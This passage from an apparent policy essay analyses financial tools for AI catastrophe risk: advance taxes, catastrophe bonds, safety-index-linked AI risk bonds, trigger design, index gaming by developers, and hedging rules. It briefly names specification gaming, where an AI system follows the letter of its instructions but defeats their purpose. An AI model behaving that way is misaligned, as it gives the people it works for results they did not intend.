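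The difficulty is setting the price. Suppose the government values the loss at $1,000 trillion, which is roughly nine years of world output and arguably far too low. A developer's premium would then depend almost entirely on a guess about probability:

| Estimated yearly chance of extinction | Yearly premium | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100m | $50m |
| 1 in 1 million | $1bn | $500m |
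| 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $500bn |

The $300m precaution would be worth taking at a chance of 1 in 1 million but not at 1 in 10 million. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, no developer could pay the premium, so charging it would amount to a ban.

Experts' estimates are closer to the top of that range. Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI causes an extinction-level event. Spread evenly over a century, that is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which implies an annual premium of $500bn for the whole industry. A government that believed the 5% figure would have to ask why it was letting developers pay to take the risk at all, and one that wanted AI development to continue would be tempted to choose a much lower estimate.

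Trout suggests that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might eventually help the government set premiums. They could be useful for disasters that people survive, but they can't price extinction directly, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

A developer would find an advance tax hard to hedge, because it would owe the money every year whether or not anything went wrong. It could raise its prices to recover the cost, but it would still save money by reducing the risk. Its best way to avoid the tax would be to look safer than it was, so the tax would depend on inspectors who could detect this.

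## Catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds

With a catastrophe bond, a developer would also pay every year, before any harm occurred, but to investors instead of the government. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes, and two recent proposals would adapt them to AI.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose a developer wants $1bn of protection for three years. It sets up a separate company, which sells $1bn of bonds to investors and puts the cash in a trust that holds safe assets, such as government securities. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon of, say, 10% ($100m), on top of the interest the trust earns. If an event defined in the contract (the trigger) occurs within the three years, the trust pays out some or all of the $1bn, and the investors lose that much. Otherwise, they get their $1bn back at the end.

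Jamaica got such protection through a $150m catastrophe bond that the World Bank issued in 2024. The trigger depends on a hurricane's path and central air pressure. After Hurricane Melissa struck in 2025, an outside firm calculated the payout, and Jamaica received the full $150m (World Bank, 2025).

Despite its name, a catastrophe bond does the opposite of the bond that a coal company posts and may forfeit:

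| | $1bn bond posted by the developer | $1bn catastrophe bond with a fixed coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Who puts up the $1bn | The developer | Investors |
| Who loses it in an accident | The developer | Investors |
| Developer's yearly saving on the $1bn from halving a 1% risk | $5m | Nothing |

In the running example, the catastrophe bond would pay $1bn of the $100bn accident bill. This would slightly weaken the incentive to take care for a developer that could pay the whole bill itself. A developer with $20bn would lose everything with or without the bond, so the bond would mainly give the victims another $1bn.

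A catastrophe bond can make a developer more careful only if the coupon depends on how careful the developer is. This hardly matters for a bond that covers Jamaica against hurricanes, because the country can't prevent them.

### A coupon tied to a safety index

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an essay for AI Frontiers, propose a coupon with two parts: a base rate and a surcharge that depends on the developer's safety. (Daniel Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he might gain business from the idea. Gabriel Weil is the law professor who proposed punitive damages for warning incidents.)

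A new Catastrophic Risk Index would determine the surcharge. An industry consortium or standards body could compile it from the work of existing evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and let outsiders audit them. A government could also require a minimum amount of these bonds for a licence.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking on an unfamiliar risk, which makes the coupon 10% to 14%. This is a reasonable guess. The trade publication Artemis reports that when the insurer Beazley sold a bond covering cyber disasters in December 2025, the riskiest part had an expected loss of 2.05% and paid 10.5%. It also reports that a 2026 bond covering terrorism paid only 6% for a similar expected loss.

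If five developers each spent $10m a year on coupons, together they could support $350m to $500m of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years.

### Letting investors judge the risk

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) propose "AI risk bonds", whose yield investors would decide. The bonds are meant more for misbehaviour by current AI systems than for extreme disasters. One example is specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Each developer would define its own trigger before selling the bond, and victims would receive the money directly.

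In their model, an AI system has an uncertain impact, with harm counted as negative. Investors believe that the impact has an average of μ and that its unpredictability is s. The bond pays out if the impact is as bad as a threshold, τ, or worse. For the bell-shaped distribution they use (the logistic), the chance of a payout is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

An investor can put one unit of money into a safe asset that returns r, or into the bond, which returns R if there is no payout and nothing if there is. If a measures how much the investor dislikes risk, the two are equally attractive when

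(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

So R must rise with p. A developer can lower its yield by improving the system's average impact or making its behaviour more predictable, as long as the trigger is worse than the average impact.

For example, if the trigger is four units below the average and s is 1, the chance of a payout is 1.8%. If an audit convinces investors that s is only 0.8, they would put the chance at 0.7%. If the safe interest rate is 4%, investors who are indifferent to risk would then accept 4.7% instead of 5.9%, saving the developer about $12m a year on a $1bn bond. Risk-averse investors would reduce the rate they demand by more.

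Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand a higher yield if a developer defines its trigger too narrowly, but their own model implies the opposite, because a more extreme trigger lowers p and therefore R. Investors lose money when the bond pays out, so they would be happy with a trigger that was almost never met. They might well demand a higher yield for a vague trigger, but someone else would have to make sure that the bond covered enough harm to be useful.

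The two proposals compare as follows:

| | AI catastrophe bond | AI risk bond |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The developer, through a separate company | The developer |
| Who pays the coupon or yield | The developer | The developer |
| What triggers a payout | A court award, a measurable event or industry-wide losses | An event that the developer defines |
| Who grades safety | The body that runs the index | Accredited independent auditors |
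| How safety affects the price | Through a surcharge set by the index | Through the yield investors demand |

### How large would the surcharge have to be?

Suppose taking the $300m precaution lowers a developer's coupon by two percentage points. On a $1bn bond, that saves the developer $20m a year, a fifteenth of the precaution's cost. To cover the whole cost, the bond would have to be $15bn or the coupon would have to fall by 30 percentage points.

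Even a two-point drop in the coupon is more than the change in risk would justify by itself. Halving a 1% risk lowers investors' expected loss by half a point, so the coupon would fall by two points only if investors charged four times their expected loss.

The bond could be smaller if the developer also had its own money at stake:

| Developer's own money at stake | Yearly saving without the bond | Bond needed if the coupon falls by 2 points | Bond needed if it falls by 5 points |
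|---|---|---|---|
| None, because it expects to escape liability | Nothing | $15bn | $6bn |
| $20bn | $100m | $10bn | $4bn |
| $50bn | $250m | $2.5bn | $1bn |

A $15bn bond would equal more than a fifth of the catastrophe bond market, which Artemis (2026) put at $67.6bn in late November. A $2.5bn bond is more plausible, but it would still be at least half of what Reti and Weil hope the AI industry might eventually sell. At their coupon rates, it would cost $250m to $350m a year, so a developer probably wouldn't issue one that large unless the law required it.

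The first bonds would give developers almost no incentive to take an expensive precaution. If five developers shared a $500m market equally, a difference of two percentage points would be worth $2m a year to each.

### What happened with sustainability-linked bonds

Companies already sell bonds whose coupons depend on their conduct. A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond pays investors a higher coupon if it misses a target, usually for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) estimates that the average chance of missing the target is only 14% to 39%, which suggests that companies choose easy targets.

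The penalties are also small. The food company General Mills sold a $500m bond that would cost it an extra $1.25m a year if it missed its target, when its total interest bill was $431m. The Italian energy company Enel missed its targets, and the penalty on ten bonds raised its interest costs by €25m, or 0.44%. Issuers that promise larger penalties tend to set later deadlines, which leaves fewer years in which they might have to pay.

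Even so, *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024) finds that issuers reduced their emissions relative to their size about seven percentage points a year faster than other companies did. In the paper's model, a penalty works only if it is large enough compared with the cost of meeting the target. Berrada and colleagues take the faster reductions as a sign that the average penalty is large enough, but it is hard to believe that penalties like General Mills's are. Companies that already planned to cut emissions had the most to gain from selling these bonds, so they might have made the cuts anyway.

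Investors did not always get a good deal either. Berrada and colleagues find that 36% of the bonds sold for more than they would have been worth even if the company had been certain to pay the penalty. AI bond investors could also overpay, especially if they wanted to support safety.

### Gaming the index

A surcharge large enough to make real precautions profitable for developers would also make it profitable to spend heavily on cheating. Suppose a developer with $15bn of bonds could get the two-point reduction by spending $50m on preparing for the evaluators' tests. It would save $300m a year without becoming any safer.

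Papyshev and colleagues suggest sensible ways to protect auditors' independence. A neutral body would assign auditors in rotation, auditors could not sell consulting to the developers they audit, and an oversight board would review a random sample of their reports. These rules would make auditors less eager to please developers, but they wouldn't help auditors detect dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

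Investors would have a reason to look for inflated scores, because an inflated score would mean they were earning too little for the risk. But they would know much less than the developer. For this reason, Trout and colleagues doubt that bond prices could reveal much about AI risk, and they conclude that the bonds can't replace safety standards, underwriting and audits.

### Arguments over triggers

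Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger. A trigger based on court awards would be accurate but slow. In 2005 investors bought $405m of bonds covering the claims of an insurer for the oil industry. It took years to find out how much they had lost, according to Artemis' *Avalon Re Ltd*. They lost $12.69m, mostly because of an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England.

A bond that pays out when a measurable event occurs can release money faster, but the event may not match the harm. Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 because the air pressure had not fallen far enough, even though the prime minister had declared the whole island a disaster area (Insurance Journal, 2025). The World Bank's pandemic bonds had seven payout conditions, and the coronavirus did not meet them all until April 2020 (Meenan, *The future of pandemic financing*).

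There is no agreement on a suitable measurement for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that an outage or the withdrawal of a model may have little to do with the losses that insurers cover. Experts could also disagree about whether AI had caused the harm, as they could with a bond that a developer forfeits.

Fast payment could also let a developer profit from an accident, if it received $1bn before anyone had shown that it was liable and courts later ruled that it owed nothing. Reti and Weil suggest a compromise in which a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it. Victims would still have to wait for the ruling, but the money would be available if they won.

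A trigger based on industry-wide losses would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame. But careful and careless developers would then have the same chance of a payout, so the surcharge would have to provide all the incentive to be careful.

### Would anyone buy the bonds?

The closest precedent is a bond that Credit Suisse sold in 2016 to cover its own operational failures, such as cyber attacks and misconduct by employees. The bank wanted to sell CHF630m but sold only CHF220m, at coupons of 4.5% and 5.5%. According to Artemis' *Operational Re, Credit Suisse’s op-risk cat bond, settles at CHF220m*, most specialist funds did not invest, and many of their managers said the risk was hard or impossible to quantify.

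Credit Suisse still had to bear the first CHF3.5bn of losses in a year, so it kept a strong reason to prevent ordinary failures. But it also wanted to hold less capital against operational risk (Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse’s Catastrophe Bonds Should Outlive the Bank*, 2023), and the bond reduced what regulators required, reportedly cutting the bank's risk-weighted assets by CHF1.25bn (Artemis' *Operational Re cat bond helps Credit Suisse RWA capital position*). If an AI regulator let catastrophe bonds count towards a capital requirement in the same way, developers could use investors' money in place of their own.

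Catastrophe bonds are expensive because investors must put up the full amount in advance, whereas an insurer can use the same capital to back many policies. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Investors are still interested. Beazley returned in November 2026 to sell at least another $200m of cyber catastrophe bonds, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026).

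Reti and Weil argue that weak demand would be informative because it might mean that AI is riskier than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors did not know how to judge the risk, as with Credit Suisse.

### Investors who bet against technology shares

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would probably make AI companies' shares fall just as the bondholders lost their money. Carrier Management (2026) reports that rumours about Anthropic's hacking-capable model Claude Mythos were enough to trigger a sell-off in cybersecurity shares in March 2026.

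Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. Suppose a fund holds $10m of AI catastrophe bonds, and its bet would gain $8m if an accident caused shares to crash. If the accident also wiped out the full value of the bonds, the fund's net loss would be $2m.

If investors hedge their AI bonds, that need not make the developer less careful, because it still pays the same coupon and gets a discount for being safer, whoever ultimately bears the loss. The five per cent rule bans sponsors from hedging because they choose the loans, but a fund that buys an AI bond doesn't run the developer's laboratory. If hedging makes the fund willing to accept a lower coupon, developers can afford more cover.

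However, hedging could do some harm to AI risk bonds, because their yields depend on investors' judgement. A fund that had hedged nearly all its losses might buy whichever bond paid most, without asking why. If many funds did this, reckless developers would pay too little. An index that set the surcharge independently would avoid this problem.

### Developers in the same market

A public market in AI disaster risk would give insurers a useful price, but it would also help developers escape their obligations. A developer required to keep a $5bn share of its own risk would struggle to find a bank willing to sell it that much protection privately. In a large public market, it could buy the same protection in small amounts from sellers who didn't know who was buying.

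As with any hedge, the developer would then gain from the precaution only if traders could see it and charged less for protection. The developer would also know about dangerous flaws before anyone else, and could buy protection while it was still cheap.

Employees could do the same. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that OpenAI fired someone who had allegedly used confidential information to bet on prediction markets. American regulators may ban some bets on disasters. In June 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission proposed a framework for deciding whether contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or unlawful activity are against the public interest, according to Manatt's *CFTC Defines the Rules of the Road for Prediction Markets*. A contract on an AI-assisted terrorist attack would presumably fall under it, but one on an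 accidental blackout might not.

Developers could also cancel out the surcharge. If an affiliate bought the developer's own $1bn bond, an extra $20m in coupons would stay within the group, as a premium does when a company insures itself through a captive insurer. The group would again risk losing its own $1bn, but halving that risk is worth only $5m a year. Alternatively, the developer could buy a contract that paid it $20m whenever its safety score fell.

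Disclosure would make such hedging harder. If developers had to report every position that gained from an AI disaster or a lower safety score, regulators could calculate each developer's net exposure, and sellers could charge more or refuse to trade. Reports would have to cover affiliates and senior staff, and regulators would need to see them soon after each trade, because a yearly report could arrive after an accident.

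A position limit, which caps how much of a contract one party may hold, would work even if sellers didn't read the reports. With a $1bn limit, the developer with the $5bn share would still have at least $4bn at stake. But the limit would have to count related companies together and include private and foreign contracts, or the developer could split its hedge among them. It should also be much stricter for developers than for insurers and investors, who need to hedge to offer cover. A complete ban on hedging by developers would be simpler for the surcharge and any share of risk that developers must keep.

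These rules are not urgent while the market is tiny. The largest cyber catastrophe bond at the end of 2025 was $300m, so nobody could hedge $5bn in a market like that. But a market big enough to sell the $15bn bond would probably be big enough for a $5bn hedge, so regulators would need to have the rules ready before then.
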